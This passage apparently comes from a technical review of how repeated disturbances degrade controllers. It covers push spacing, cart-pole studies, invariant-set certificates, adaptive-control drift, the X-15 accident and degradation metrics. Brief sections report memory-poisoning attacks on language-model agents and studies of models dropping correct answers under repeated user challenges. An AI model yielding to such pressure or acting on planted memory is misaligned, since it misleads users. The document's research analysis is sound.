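The limit on push size is 1.53 for a push every second step, 2.11 for every third and 4.19 for every tenth, and it approaches 5 as the spacing grows. Pushes of 2 every third step cause no failure, but the controller fails on the fourth push if they come every second step and on the third if they come every step. A report that a controller "survived pushes of 2" is therefore incomplete unless it also gives their spacing.

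The direction of the pushes matters as much. When a push comes at every step, alternating between right and left, the controller withstands sizes up to 5. A push to the right moves the pole to $w$, the next push to the left mostly reverses that movement, and the controller can cancel the rest. Pushes in random directions also partly cancel. At a size of 0.9, the quickest failure requires 15 pushes in a row to the right, and the chance of that in any given 15 pushes is 1 in 32,768.

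Real plants accumulate disturbances too. In Chen and colleagues' attack on the congestion controller LP, the packet queue was the state that carried over from one burst to the next.

### Noise, steps, impulses and waves on a cart-pole

In *Characterising the Robustness of Reinforcement Learning for Continuous Control using Disturbance Injection* (2022), Glossop, Panerati and colleagues compared several forms of disturbance on a cart-pole, a standard test task in which a cart moves along a rail to keep a hinged pole upright. They trained controllers with four reinforcement learning algorithms. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) and soft actor-critic (SAC) are general-purpose. Robust adversarial reinforcement learning (RARL) trains the controller against a learned adversary, and its extension RAP uses a population of adversaries so that the controller does not adapt to just one.

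The researchers disturbed the sensor readings, the force on the cart, or the plant, which they disturbed by tapping the top of the pole. They used white noise, which varies randomly from one time step to the next, and four regular forms. A step disturbance began two time steps into the run and stayed on. An impulse began at the same time but lasted only two time steps. A sawtooth wave rose steadily, dropped back at once and repeated, while a triangle wave rose and fell at the same rate. Each run lasted at most 250 time steps, and the researchers averaged 25 runs from the same starting state for each setting.

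The effect of duration was clearest for false sensor readings. An impulse had no significant effect on any of the four controllers, even at very high values. Under a sawtooth wave, all four had great difficulty balancing the pole and their scores quickly dropped to zero. Under a triangle wave, the scores dropped even earlier. This is probably because a two-step error causes only a couple of bad actions, which the controller corrects once its readings are accurate again. A wave that continues throughout the run gives the controller little opportunity to recover.

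Impulse forces on the cart or pole lowered scores as dramatically as step forces did, although Glossop and colleagues had expected impulses to be easier to handle. This fits the one-dimensional example, where the pole cannot recover from a single push beyond 5, however long it is then left undisturbed. A step did far more damage than white noise because it always pushes the same way, while noise pushes in both directions and partly cancels out. PPO coped best with a step in the force on the cart, and its score stayed almost ideal up to 5 newtons.

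The study varied the size of each disturbance, so its results do not show how the controllers' limits change with the spacing between disturbances. Its score also does not reflect some failures, because it is averaged over only the steps each run lasted. Each step earned up to 1 point for keeping the cart and pole close to their target, and a run that ended early lost no points for the steps it missed. The researchers had to replay the sawtooth runs to see that RARL and RAP failed more often than PPO and SAC.

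Glossop and colleagues concluded that the two algorithms designed for robustness were not consistently much better than the general-purpose ones. Training with white noise did not help much either, and controllers trained without noise usually did best on noisy tests. Robust training looks better in the supplementary results. Random taps raised the PPO controller's tracking error from 0.2 to 20.6, but after training with widely varied pole lengths and masses, its error under taps was only 1.5. RARL with a moderately strong adversary roughly halved the error under taps but raised the undisturbed error from 0.2 to 3.0.

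These results are from 2022 and apply to a simple plant. Tests with standard waveforms can also miss a weakness that depends on the exact order of the pushes, as the conventional schedules did in Shi and colleagues' 2024 push tests on a four-legged robot.

### Resonance and the worst sequence

In the one-dimensional example, the worst sequence is a constant push, because the pole only drifts one way. Many plants instead sway back and forth when disturbed. For these, pushes that change direction in time with the sway are worse than a constant push because they make the sway grow, just as well-timed pushes raise a playground swing.

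Wang, Weng and Daniel (2019), in *Verification of Neural Network Control Policy Under Persistent Adversarial Perturbation*, calculated such a sequence for a cart-pole under a small neural network. They approximated the closed loop as a linear system, in which the effects of separate disturbances simply add up. Let $\Phi[t]$ be the effect that a disturbance of size 1 has on the pole's angle $t$ steps later. The angle at step $T$ is then approximately

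$$x[T] = \sum_{\tau=0}^{T} \Phi[T-\tau]\, w[\tau]$$

If no disturbance may exceed $\bar w$, the sum is largest when every term is positive, which gives

$$w[\tau] = \bar w \cdot \text{sign}\left(\Phi[T-\tau]\right)$$

Small changes add up over time within one run, by the same arithmetic the fast gradient sign method uses to add up small changes across the pixels of one image.

Wang and colleagues falsified the reading of the pole's angle by up to 0.07°. During a million steps of random errors within this limit, the pole never leaned more than about 0.07°. A designed sequence of errors lasting only 2,500 steps, or 50 seconds, made it lean 0.44°, which is 29 standard deviations from the average in the random test. The pole did not fall, so the experiment shows that a designed sequence can amplify the effect of small errors, but not that it can make the controller fail.

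A test also has to run long enough for the effects to build up. Wang and colleagues found that many networks earned a perfect reward in training runs but became unstable when the simulation ran longer. They had to change the reward to get a more stable controller for their experiments. In the one-dimensional example, a controller facing pushes of 0.84 would pass a 26-step test but fail at step 27.

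### A set of states that the loop never leaves

Since no test can try every sequence, some researchers look for a mathematical proof that no allowed sequence causes a failure. The proof usually relies on an invariant set, a set of states that one step never leaves. Song, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Toward AI Trustworthiness*, explain why this is enough to keep a loop without disturbances in the set forever. Because each step from the set ends in the set, the next one starts there too. When the plant also receives pushes, the one-step condition has to hold for every push within the budget. If the set also contains no failure states, checking a single step covers runs of any length.

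For the one-dimensional example, take the interval from $-a$ to $a$ and pushes of up to $\bar w$ in either direction. After its correction, the controller leaves a lean of at most $1.2a - 1$, or zero if that is negative. The interval is therefore invariant if

$$\max(0,\ 1.2a - 1) + \bar w \le a$$

For pushes of up to 0.5, this holds for any $a$ from 0.5 to 2.5. If the pole starts within 2.5 of upright, it stays within that range whatever the order and spacing of the pushes. For pushes of up to 0.9, $a$ would have to be at least 0.9 and at most 0.5, so no interval works.

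A neural network has no such simple formula for its correction. Wang and colleagues instead look for a limit $\bar y$ on the sensor readings and a limit $\bar u$ on the network's output that satisfy two conditions. With their allowance for errors in the plant model left out, these are

$$|\pi(y)| \le \bar u \ \text{ whenever } |y| \le \bar y, \qquad G_w \bar w + G_u \bar u \le \bar y$$

The first condition keeps the network's output within $\bar u$ for all readings within $\bar y$. In the second condition, $G_w$ and $G_u$ are the total effects that a disturbance and an output, respectively, can have on all later readings, ignoring any cancellation between those effects. If all earlier readings were within $\bar y$, then all earlier outputs were within $\bar u$, and the second condition keeps the next reading within $\bar y$. The readings therefore stay within $\bar y$ forever.

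The two limits depend on each other, because a wider range of readings allows larger outputs, which may widen the range of readings further. The algorithm starts with a range of zero, calculates the outputs this allows and the new range those outputs allow, and repeats with the larger range. It finds a certificate if the range stops growing before passing the safety limit, and stops without one if the range passes the limit first. An uncontrolled pole falls over, which would make the sums infinite. Wang and colleagues therefore approximate the network by a linear controller that keeps the pole up, treat this controller as part of the plant, and bound only the difference between the network and the approximation.

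They bound the network itself with software originally developed for classifiers. *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (Li, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) explains how one widely used tool does this. Many networks are built from units that pass on a positive input unchanged and turn a negative one into zero, so the graph of each unit has a kink at zero. If the input can lie anywhere between −1 and 1, the tool encloses the graph between straight lines. The upper line rises from 0 at an input of −1 to 1 at an input of 1, so at an input of zero it allows an output of 0.5, although the real output is 0. Combining the lines for all units gives a guaranteed but loose bound on the whole network. If the bound is too loose, the tool divides the range of inputs and treats each part separately. When the division falls at zero, the unit's error disappears because the unit is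 exactly linear on each side.

### Why a certificate for each decision is not enough

A certificate for an image classifier guarantees that no allowed change to an image alters its label. The corresponding certificate for a controller guarantees that no allowed sensor error changes an action by more than a stated amount, but it does not establish where the plant ends up after a long sequence of slightly wrong actions.

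Suppose someone proves that false readings can change the correction in the one-dimensional example by at most 0.9. An error of 0.9 in the correction has the same effect as a push of 0.9, so if errors of this size can recur in the same direction, the pole fails after 15 steps. If the limit were 0.8, the pole would never fail. The certificate for a single decision has the same form in both cases, so telling them apart requires analyzing the whole loop. A controller can also fail without making any error. When pushes of 0.9 topple the pole, every correction is the best one available, but the motor is too weak.

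A certificate can also be too strict. In Glossop and colleagues' tests, a brief false reading had little effect, however large it was. A certificate that required the action to stay nearly unchanged for every such reading would reject controllers that recover easily.

Analysts can chain single-step bounds. They calculate all the states the plant can reach in one step, use these as the starting states for the next step, and repeat. Li and colleagues describe this as a way to prove safety over a limited time. Each calculation slightly overestimates the reachable states, and the overestimates can build up just as real disturbances do. After enough steps, the calculated set may include a failure state the real plant could never reach.

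### What the guarantee costs

A certificate is conservative if it rejects states or disturbances that are safe. One cause is that the analysis loses track of how quantities vary together. In the one-dimensional example, a lean of up to 0.8 would grow to at most 0.96, and the correction, which also lies between −0.96 and 0.96, always cancels it exactly. An analysis that kept only the two separate ranges would allow a sum as large as 1.92. Li and colleagues' tool tracks linear relationships between quantities, which makes its bounds much tighter.

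Wang and colleagues compared their certificate with an older method that describes the network by a single number, the largest ratio of its output to its input. The older method could not certify anything for reading errors above 0.014°, while the new one guaranteed that the pole would stay within 0.7° for errors up to about 0.074°, 5.3 times as large. At an error of 0.07°, their designed attack moved the pole to 0.44°, so the true worst case at that level is between 0.44° and 0.7°. For errors below 0.014°, the attack and the certificate gave the same limit, so the worst case is known.

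The shape of the set causes further losses. The tool that Li and colleagues describe checks boxes, which limit each state variable separately. But a pole leaning to the right may be safe while swinging back to the left and bound to fall while swinging further right. A box that includes that lean and that rightward speed also includes their dangerous combination. Li and colleagues warn that requiring stability throughout a box is likely to fail even if a valid certificate exists. They instead have the tool check the condition only for states in a curved set within the box.

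Song and colleagues deal with the same problem by training a second, reversible network that distorts the coordinates until the curved set becomes a box. They then use the verification tool to prove that the loop never leaves the box. The controller stays fixed, as it would if a manufacturer submitted it to a regulator. They found invariant sets for all 45 of their test systems, while a method adapted from earlier work found none. But their formulation has no disturbance term, so a push could still move the plant out of the set.

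Other certificates use a learned function to mark the boundary of the safe states. *Extracting Forward Invariant Sets from Neural Network-Based Control Barrier Functions* (2025) treats such a function only as a candidate and searches within its boundary for a smaller set that is provably invariant. This set may leave out many safe states. *Your PID Is Already a Neural Network* (2026) measures this for a simple controller with three learned weights. For one version, 0.52% of random starting states led to instability in simulation, but the certificate covered only 88.4%, so about 11% were stable in simulation but not certified. For another version, the certificate covered 99.99%, and none of the simulated runs became unstable.

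The type of disturbance also limits what a proof can guarantee. *Safe and Robust Domains of Attraction for Discrete-Time Systems* (2026) derives a set in which the state remains, and converges to its resting point, under any allowed sequence of disturbances. Convergence requires that the disturbances have no effect at the resting point, which may be true of an error in the assumed friction. A shove moves a plant that is at rest, so a certificate against repeated shoves can guarantee only that the plant stays within bounds.

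Systems with more state variables are harder to certify. Halving the range of every variable produces 16 boxes for a cart-pole, which has four variables, and more than a billion for a robot with 30. The tool that Li and colleagues describe divides only the variable that most affects the bound at each step, and it can process tens of thousands of boxes at once on a graphics processor. It can still run out of time, in which case the result is inconclusive.

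The proof also applies only to the model of the plant. Wang and colleagues showed that their method works when this model comes from data. They simulated up to 100 short runs of a cart-pole, fitted a linear model and estimated its largest likely error by refitting it to 100 resampled datasets. The certificate came close to the one based on the true linear model. However, in their experience the error estimate holds only with high probability, so a plant that deviates from the model by more than estimated could still leave the certified set.

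## Repeated perturbation across runs

Before each run, the tester normally returns the plant to its starting state. A robot still rocking at the end of one run begins the next standing still. Earlier runs can then affect later ones only through something the reset doesn't change. A frozen controller, whose weights stay fixed after training, carries nothing over, but an adaptive controller adjusts its parameters during use and may begin the next run with different ones. A language model with fixed weights can still behave differently because of what the conversation already contains.

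### Frozen controllers and the chance of at least one failure

If a simulator gives a frozen controller the same starting state, disturbances and noise, it produces the same run, and a hundred repetitions contain no more information than one. Repetition helps only when something varies, such as the sensor noise or the point in the robot's step at which a push lands. Each run is then another opportunity for an unlucky combination. If every run fails with probability $p$ and the runs are independent, the probability of at least one failure in $n$ runs is

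$$1 - (1 - p)^n$$

With a 1% chance of failure per run, this gives 63% for 100 runs.

The formula assumes every run carries the same risk. Suppose delivery robots with identical controllers each work in one building. In half the buildings, the floors are easy and the robot never falls. In the other half, it falls on 2% of its trips. The average is still 1%, but the chance that a robot falls at least once in 100 trips is now only 43%, because half the robots never fall. The table adds a more extreme case.

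| Where the risk lies | 1 trip | 10 trips | 100 trips | 1,000 trips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% per trip in every building | 1% | 9.6% | 63% | nearly 100% |
| 2% per trip in half the buildings | 1% | 9.1% | 43% | 50% |
| Certain failure in 1% of the buildings | 1% | 1% | 1% | 1% |

A tester can't distinguish these cases with one trip per building, so they have to make repeated trips in the same building. The cases also differ only if the robot stays in one building. If it moved to a randomly chosen building before each trip, every trip would again carry a 1% risk, and the risk over 100 trips would be 63% in all three cases.

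For an attacker who needs only one success in many attempts, a 1% chance of success on the first attempt could grow to near certainty after 1,000 attempts or stay at 1%. Measuring the attacker's chances therefore requires a test that makes that many attempts on each target.

Unequal risk can also make a group of controllers appear to improve when none of them has learned anything. Among the robots in the second row that complete 100 trips without a fall, 88% work in safe buildings, and the average risk on the next trip is 0.23%, down from the original 1%.

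Failure counts can reveal such differences. If every building carries a 1% risk, the number of falls in 100 trips has a mean of 1 and a variance of 0.99. In the second row, the mean is the same but the variance is 1.98, twice as large. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, warn that failure records from real use can have this excess variation, called overdispersion, and recommend statistical models that allow for it. An analysis that ignores it will produce error margins that are too narrow.

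Identical copies of a controller do not fail independently. If two controllers each fail 1% of the time and a vehicle needs only one of them to work, the combined failure rate would be 0.01% if their failures were independent. But if both have the same weights and fail in the same situations, the rate stays at 1%. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which AI agents built on the same model often failed together.

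An adversary can carry over what it learned in earlier runs even when the controller carries nothing over. The driving networks that Kuutti and colleagues tested did not change between runs, but the adversary controlling the lead car learned how to make them crash. A failure rate that rises from run to run may therefore show only that the adversary is getting better.

### How disturbances can damage an adaptive controller

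An adaptive controller changes its own settings so that it can handle a plant whose properties its designer doesn't know exactly. In one common form, a gain $k$ sets how strongly the controller reacts to a measured signal $w$. The controller changes this gain according to the error $e$, the difference between what the plant does and what it should do:

$$k(t) = k(0) + \int_0^t w(\tau)\,e(\tau)\,d\tau$$

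If a better gain can remove the error, $k$ changes until the error disappears and then settles. A persistent disturbance keeps the error from disappearing, so the controller keeps adapting to an error that no gain can remove.

Rohrs, Valavani and colleagues (1983), in *Robustness of Continuous-Time Adaptive Control Algorithms in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, analysed what happens when a vibration of frequency $\omega$ enters both signals:

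$$w = b + c\sin\omega t, \qquad e = a\sin(\omega t + \varphi)$$

The constant $b$ has no lasting effect, because the sine wave it multiplies averages out to zero. The product of the two sine waves does not average out. Its mean is $\tfrac{1}{2}ac\cos\varphi$, so apart from a small ripple,

$$k(t) \approx k(0) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,ac\cos\varphi\cdot t$$

This steady movement is parameter drift. If $a$ and $c$ are both 0.1 and the two waves are in step ($\varphi = 0$), the gain rises by 0.005 a second. Halving the vibration in both signals cuts the drift to a quarter of that rate but doesn't stop it. Unlike the leaning pole in the previous section, this rule can't withstand even a small disturbance forever.

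Suppose the loop becomes unstable once the gain has risen by 5, and each run lasts 100 seconds. The gain rises by 0.5 per run. If the tester resets the plant but not the gain, the controller reaches the instability threshold at the end of the tenth run. If the tester also resets the gain, the controller never fails. A report on an adaptive controller therefore has to state whether the tester reset the controller's parameters between runs.

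Instability follows because a high gain makes the controller react to fast motions of the plant that the designer's model left out. Rohrs and colleagues pointed out that every physical system has such motions, and that no engineer can shield a plant from every small disturbance, such as the 60 Hz hum of mains electricity. The stability proofs for adaptive controllers had allowed for neither. A disturbance can make an adaptive loop unstable, whereas in a linear design with fixed gains it moves the plant without affecting the loop's stability. Rohrs and colleagues proved that the adaptive rule can amplify a signal without limit, but they described the step from there to instability as somewhat heuristic and supported it with simulations. They concluded that engineers could not use the existing algorithms with confidence.

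Later designs limit the drift by keeping the parameters within a bounded set. *A Historical Perspective of Adaptive Control and Learning* (2021) describes such designs and compares the drift to wind-up, in which a conventional controller keeps adding up an error it can't remove. In *Adaptive Control of Scalar Plants in the Presence of Unmodeled Dynamics*, Hussain, Matsutani and colleagues (2013) proved that bounding the parameters keeps the whole system bounded for a class of neglected dynamics that includes the Rohrs counterexample. Their proof covers plants with a single state variable, and a bounded system may still perform badly.

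Another remedy, sigma-modification, constantly pulls the parameter back towards a chosen value. *Global Stability Notions to Enhance the Rigor and Robustness of Adaptive Control* (2024) applies it to an example in which the estimate would otherwise rise for as long as the disturbance lasts and slowly drive up the control input. The drawback is that sigma-modification also pulls the parameter back from useful changes.

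### The X-15 accident of 1967

The loss of an X-15 rocket-powered research aircraft on 15 November 1967 is a well-known warning about adaptive control. This X-15 had a controller that adjusted its own gains as air density and speed changed. According to *The X-15 3-65 Accident*, the aircraft went out of control at 230,000 feet and nearly five times the speed of sound. The pilot, Michael Adams, was killed. Dennehy, Orr and colleagues (2014), in *A Comprehensive Analysis of the X-15 Flight 3-65 Accident*, call it the only aerospace flight accident to kill the crew of a vehicle with an adaptive flight control system.

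NASA's *50 Years Later, the X-15 Is Still a Platform for Knowledge* traces the start of the accident to an electrical anomaly in an onboard experiment, which spread to the guidance and control equipment. The aircraft entered a spin and came out of it into an upside-down dive. Its control surfaces then began to swing back and forth at their maximum rate, and the aircraft broke up seconds later. NASA says the adaptive system contributed to the accident.

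The accident supports a narrower conclusion than the Rohrs analysis. An adaptive controller made an emergency worse, but a fault on that flight triggered it, and the system had worked on earlier flights. The accident is therefore not good evidence that small disturbances from many flights can add up.

### Weights and memories that change in use

A neural network that continues to train after deployment resembles an adaptive controller with a very large number of gains. The Rohrs result does not transfer directly, because it depends on a particular update rule. But both systems learn from data that an adversary can influence, and both may keep what they learn after the disturbance has ended.

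Pan and colleagues recommend treating every retained update as a repair that creates a new version, which the operator must requalify and monitor. They also want an independent check and human approval for important changes. Their perspective paper includes no experiment on learning in use, so it doesn't show how quickly such a system would degrade. But their rule follows from what a test measures, since results for one set of weights do not necessarily hold for the next.

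In *Learning Perturbation Robust Policies for LLM Agents with Stable Optimization*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) removed 20% of the channels in one type of layer from a language-model agent trained by reinforcement learning. The agent's performance on WebShop, a simulated shopping task, nearly collapsed. Language models usually tolerate such pruning when they only answer single questions, but an agent's early mistake can spoil all the steps that follow. The experiment pruned a finished agent, so it shows sensitivity to changed weights rather than damage from continued learning.

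An agent with frozen weights can still carry effects from one run to the next if it stores notes or documents between tasks. Pan and colleagues cite demonstrations in which attackers planted false material in an agent's memory, sometimes just by sending it queries, and this material could later influence the agent's actions. Restarting the task therefore doesn't make runs independent unless the tester also clears the memory. The memory has to stay in place if the test is meant to measure this weakness.

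### Time to the first wrong answer

In a conversation, the context plays a similar role over a shorter timescale. Each new answer depends on the earlier questions, challenges and answers, and opening a new conversation is equivalent to a reset. Li, Krishnan and Padman (2025), in *Time-To-Inconsistency*, measured how long nine language models kept to a correct answer while a simulated user disputed it.

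The study used 700 multiple-choice questions from 39 subjects and kept only the conversations in which the first answer was correct. Up to eight challenges followed. Some asked whether the model was sure, while others were rude, claimed expertise, said that most people disagreed, or proposed a specific wrong answer. The failure event was the first wrong answer. The data contained 36,951 turns.

The method, survival analysis, comes from studies of how long patients or machines last. Its central quantity is the hazard $h(t)$, the probability of failing in round $t$ among conversations that have survived until then. The probability of surviving through round $t$ is

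$$S(t) = \prod_{u=1}^{t}\left(1 - h(u)\right)$$

A conversation with no wrong answer after eight rounds counts as censored, meaning that any failure would have come later. The analyst does not assume that it would never have failed.

In a group of 140 test conversations, 88 failed within the eight rounds. A constant failure risk of about 12% per round would produce the same total, but the average failure would come in round 3.9. The actual average was 5.7, so the risk rose as the challenges continued. One would expect this if pressure builds up in the context.

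Li and colleagues then looked for features of a conversation that predict failure. Their Cox model multiplies a baseline hazard $h_0(t)$ by a factor that depends on these features:

$$h(t \mid X_t) = h_0(t)\exp\left(\beta^{\top} X_t\right)$$

The features $X_t$ include the subject, the difficulty, the model, and measures of how much the wording of the challenges changes. In an alternative, the accelerated failure time model, the features stretch or shrink the time to failure. In both models, an abrupt change between consecutive challenges is associated with a much higher risk of failure. For GPT-4o, the hazard ratio was about 4.7, and the corresponding factor multiplying the time to failure was about 0.15.

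The alternative model also had a lower average forecast error, about 0.18 against 0.34 for Cox. Part of that advantage may be an artefact, because one version has an error of exactly zero in the last round, which is implausible for a forecast of individual conversations.

The effect of abrupt changes is also hard to interpret. All the challenges came from eight templates, so the size of a change largely reflects which template follows which. The statistical models had no separate variable for the type of challenge. Challenges that propose a wrong answer may be both unusually worded and unusually persuasive, which would produce this result even if the change itself did no harm.

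Li and colleagues also find that the total change accumulated over a conversation protects against failure, lengthening the estimated survival time by a factor of 1.4 to 2.6, and they take this as a sign that the models adapt. This evidence is not enough to show adaptation, because a conversation that has survived several dangerous changes is more likely to be about a question the model knows well, just as a robot that has made 100 trips without a fall is more likely to work in a safe building. The paper also contradicts itself by describing the quarter of conversations with the most accumulated change as the high-risk group, with a median survival of 4.2 rounds against at least 7.8 in the low-risk group.

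A monitor based on the model gave a warning before the wrong answer in 76% of the failing conversations, typically two rounds ahead, and raised a false alarm in 19% of the others. Li and colleagues tested it only on recorded conversations, so nobody yet knows whether acting on the warnings would prevent the failures.

### Repeated attempts and recovery in a conversation

In *Consistency of Large Reasoning Models Under Multi-Turn Attacks* (2026), Li, Krishnan and Padman put the same kind of challenges, in random order, to nine models that reason at length before answering, and recorded every change between right and wrong answers. In 55% of the 1,108 conversations with at least one wrong answer, the model returned to the correct answer once and kept it until the end. In another 23% it ended with a wrong answer, and in the remaining 22% it switched back and forth at least three times.

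Time to first failure suits events that end a run better than events that can be corrected later. Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, in *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents*, applied survival analysis to 84,540 runs in which an agent could wait for a reward or claim it at once, and claiming it ended the run. A robot's fall often ends a run too. But a model may later correct a wrong answer, and the time to first failure doesn't show whether it did.

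The 2026 counts also show how misleading the independence formula can be for repeated attempts. For each model, the table compares the recorded share of conversations with at least one wrong answer to the share expected if the eight rounds were independent, calculated from the model's average rate of wrong answers per round.

| Model | Wrong answers per round | At least one in eight, if independent | At least one in eight, recorded |
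|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 | 13.7% | 69% | 52% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 10.1% | 57% | 40% |
| Qwen-3 | 5.0% | 34% | 20% |
| GPT-OSS | 1.5% | 11% | 5% |
| GPT-5.1 | 1.1% | 8% | 6% |

The formula predicts too many failures for all nine models. Wrong answers cluster in certain conversations, perhaps because some questions are easier to dispute. A wrong answer may also persist because it is now part of the context. In every model, the most common pattern was to stay wrong for at least two rounds before recovering, which fits the second explanation but doesn't exclude the first. Asking the same question in several new conversations would help to distinguish these explanations, since a question that is easy to dispute would cause failures in many of them.

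The type of challenge matters as well as the number. Proposing a specific wrong answer was the most or second most effective challenge for every model, while claiming expertise was the least effective overall. Repeating one challenge eight times could therefore give a very different result from using eight different challenges.

### Claims that a controller is antifragile

Some researchers claim that a system can improve because of disturbance, not just resist it, and they call such a system antifragile. Panda and Guo (2025), in *Robust Policy Switching for Antifragile Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction*, make this claim for a simulated drone that has to steer around moving obstacles to reach its goal while an attacker falsifies its observations.

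A selector chooses among five policies that stay fixed after training. One received standard training, and the other four received robust training, in which an adversary contributed between 10% and 40% of each action. The selector compares each policy's estimated future return on true and falsified observations and favors the policy whose estimate shifts least. It updates its preferences after each choice and gives older evidence less weight, so it can switch policies when the attack changes.

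Panda and Guo define a system as antifragile if, in response to stronger or unfamiliar attacks, it "adaptively improves its expected performance (reward) over time". Their theorem states that when the attack strength is constant for long periods or changes slowly, the expected return $R_t$ of the selected policy satisfies

$$\lim_{t\to\infty}\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}[R_t] > 0$$

The derivative is with respect to time, so the theorem is about a drone that improves while an attack continues. It does not cover how the effects of strong and weak attacks differ.

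Suppose a drone has two policies and scores 100 without an attack. Under a weak attack, policy A scores 60 and policy B scores 80. The selector starts with A, then switches to B because it scores higher, which raises the drone's score from 60 to 80. The attack then becomes stronger, and A now scores 55 and B scores 40. The drone's score drops to 40, then rises to 55 when the selector returns to A. Most people would call this adaptation because the drone improves over time under each attack, even though it performs worse under the strong attack than under the weak one, and worse under either than under none.

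Panda and Guo's own analysis points the same way. They assume that the return under attack is at least the return without one, minus a penalty proportional to the shift $d$:

$$\mathbb{E}[R_{\text{attacked}}] \ge \mathbb{E}[R_{\text{clean}}] - L\,d$$

They also found that $d$ grew linearly with attack strength for every policy. The guaranteed return therefore falls as the attack gets stronger, and it never exceeds the return without an attack.

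The proof has problems even for improvement over time. It differentiates both sides of the inequality above, but a quantity can fall while staying above a rising lower bound. The conclusion also cannot hold for a bounded return, because if the rate of improvement approached a positive number, the return would eventually exceed any limit. A selector that has found the best of five fixed policies cannot improve further. With Panda and Guo's discount of 0.8, the selector's past evidence never amounts to more than about five observations, so it will not settle completely on the best policy.

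Calculating the shift is also difficult in practice because it requires the true observations, which a drone under attack would not normally have. Panda and Guo trained the selector on shifts they calculated in simulation for increasing attack strengths.

The experiments support the more modest claim that switching between policies can be more robust than relying on one. Under strong gradient attacks, the switching drone earned about 50% more reward on average than competing methods. It also completed about 5% more flights without a conflict than adversarially trained policies and 10% more than another robust method. These figures compare different controllers under the same attack, so they don't show that the drone benefited from being attacked.

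Testing whether stress improves a controller would require several copies of it. The tester would expose some to weak attacks and others to strong ones, leave a control group undisturbed for the same time, and then give all of them the same new test. If the exposed copies did better than the control group, stress would have helped, and if the strongly attacked copies did best, stronger stress would have helped more. Retraining against an adversary can produce the first result, as it did for Shi and colleagues' four-legged robot, but there the engineers changed the weights between tests.

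## Measuring degradation

To compare controllers, or copies of one controller after different amounts of stress, a tester has to reduce many runs to a few numbers. Most of the usual metrics come from the degradation curve, which plots performance against perturbation intensity. A tester can report the curve's height at one intensity, the area under it, or the intensity at which it crosses a set threshold, but these metrics can rank the same two controllers in opposite orders.

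### Return and loss of return

Let $J(\epsilon)$ be the average return over all runs at intensity $\epsilon$, so that $J(0)$ is the undisturbed return. Absolute return is $J(\epsilon)$ itself. It has the units of the reward, so a return of 500 may be excellent for one simulated robot and hopeless for another. To compare different tasks, testers use normalised return:

$$J_{\text{norm}}(\epsilon) = \frac{J(\epsilon) - J_{\text{low}}}{J_{\text{high}} - J_{\text{low}}}$$

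The lower reference $J_{\text{low}}$ might be the return of a controller that acts at random, and $J_{\text{high}}$ that of the best known controller. Both choices affect the result. If random actions earn 20 points and the best controller earns 100, a return of 60 becomes 0.5, but with a lower reference of zero it becomes 0.6.

Relative drop compares a controller only with itself:

$$D(\epsilon) = \frac{J(0) - J(\epsilon)}{J(0)}$$

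Measuring degradation as a percentage of the original return can make a poor controller look good. A controller whose return falls from 30 to 28.5 has lost 5%, while one whose return falls from 100 to 90 has lost 10% but still has about three times the return. The percentage also depends on where zero is set, so it needs a return with a meaningful zero. If a designer adds 100 points to every run, the controller behaves the same, but a fall from 100 to 40 (60%) becomes a fall from 200 to 140 (30%). When returns are negative, the sign reverses, so a change from −50 to −75 is calculated as a drop of −50%, which looks like a gain.

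None of these numbers shows how a controller lost its return. A robot that walks badly for a whole run may collect as much reward as one that walks well for half of it and then falls.

### Two controllers and six rankings

The area under the degradation curve summarises performance over a range of intensities:

$$A(\epsilon_{\max}) = \int_0^{\epsilon_{\max}} J(\epsilon)\, d\epsilon$$

In *Parameter Stress Analysis in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), ul Abdeen and Jin subtract the undisturbed return before they integrate, so a score of zero means no net loss. In practice, testers measure the return at a few intensities and join the points with straight lines. Suppose two controllers produce these returns:

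| Intensity | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Controller A | 100 | 95 | 90 | 40 | 0 |
| Controller B | 80 | 78 | 75 | 70 | 60 |

Up to intensity 2, the area is 97.5 + 92.5 = 190 for A and 79 + 76.5 = 155.5 for B. The next two segments add 65 and 20 for A, but 72.5 and 65 for B, so over the whole range B leads by 293 to 275. The lead changes hands if the range ends at about 3.7. Other metrics divide the two controllers just as unevenly:

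| Metric | A | B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed return | 100 | 80 | A |
| Area from 0 to 2 | 190 | 155.5 | A |
| Area from 0 to 2, divided by own undisturbed return | 1.90 | 1.94 | B |
| Area from 0 to 4 | 275 | 293 | B |
| Intensity at which return falls to 70 | 2.4 | 3.0 | B |
| Intensity at which return falls to 85 | 2.1 | below 85 from the start | A |

Testers therefore have to report the range of intensities, the baseline for measuring loss, and the threshold for unacceptable degradation. A tester who picks these after seeing the curves can choose which controller wins. It is safest to fix all three in advance and publish the return at every intensity, because readers can calculate every row of the table from those ten numbers.

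The area also gives every intensity the same weight. Suppose that 60% of runs in actual use are undisturbed, and intensities 1 to 4 account for 20%, 10%, 7% and 3%. The expected return is then 90.8 for A and 77.8 for B, even though B has the larger area over the full range. This would be a good reason to choose A for a parcel-sorting machine, but for an aircraft, a return of zero in 3% of flights would probably rule A out, however high its average return.

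### Critical intensity, input by input

Critical intensity is the lowest intensity at which a stated failure occurs:

$$\epsilon_c = \min\{\epsilon : \text{the failure occurs}\}$$

The failure can be a fall, or a return at or below a threshold, as in the last two rows of the table. Controller A's value of 2.4 comes from linear interpolation between its returns at intensities 2 and 3. If A's return drops suddenly, the true value could lie almost anywhere between 2 and 3, so a tester should test more intensities where the curve is steep. The value also depends on the attack, as did the smallest force range that toppled Shi and colleagues' four-legged robot.

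A single critical intensity also hides differences between starting conditions. Bosman, Berger and colleagues measured such differences for image classifiers in *Robustness Distributions in Neural Network Verification*. For each image, they used verification tools to search for the largest limit on perturbation size within which the label provably stays the same. They tried a larger limit when the proof succeeded and a smaller one when it failed. They ran several of these queries at once because any of them could run out of time or memory.

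The result is a distribution of critical sizes over many images. For 11 of 12 networks that classify handwritten digits, the data fitted a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithms of the critical sizes follow a bell curve. The distributions for training images and new images did not differ significantly. Images that were easy to attack on one network were usually easy to attack on others. Most networks trained against attacks did not fit the log-normal pattern. For some larger networks, the proofs required too much computation to give precise distributions.

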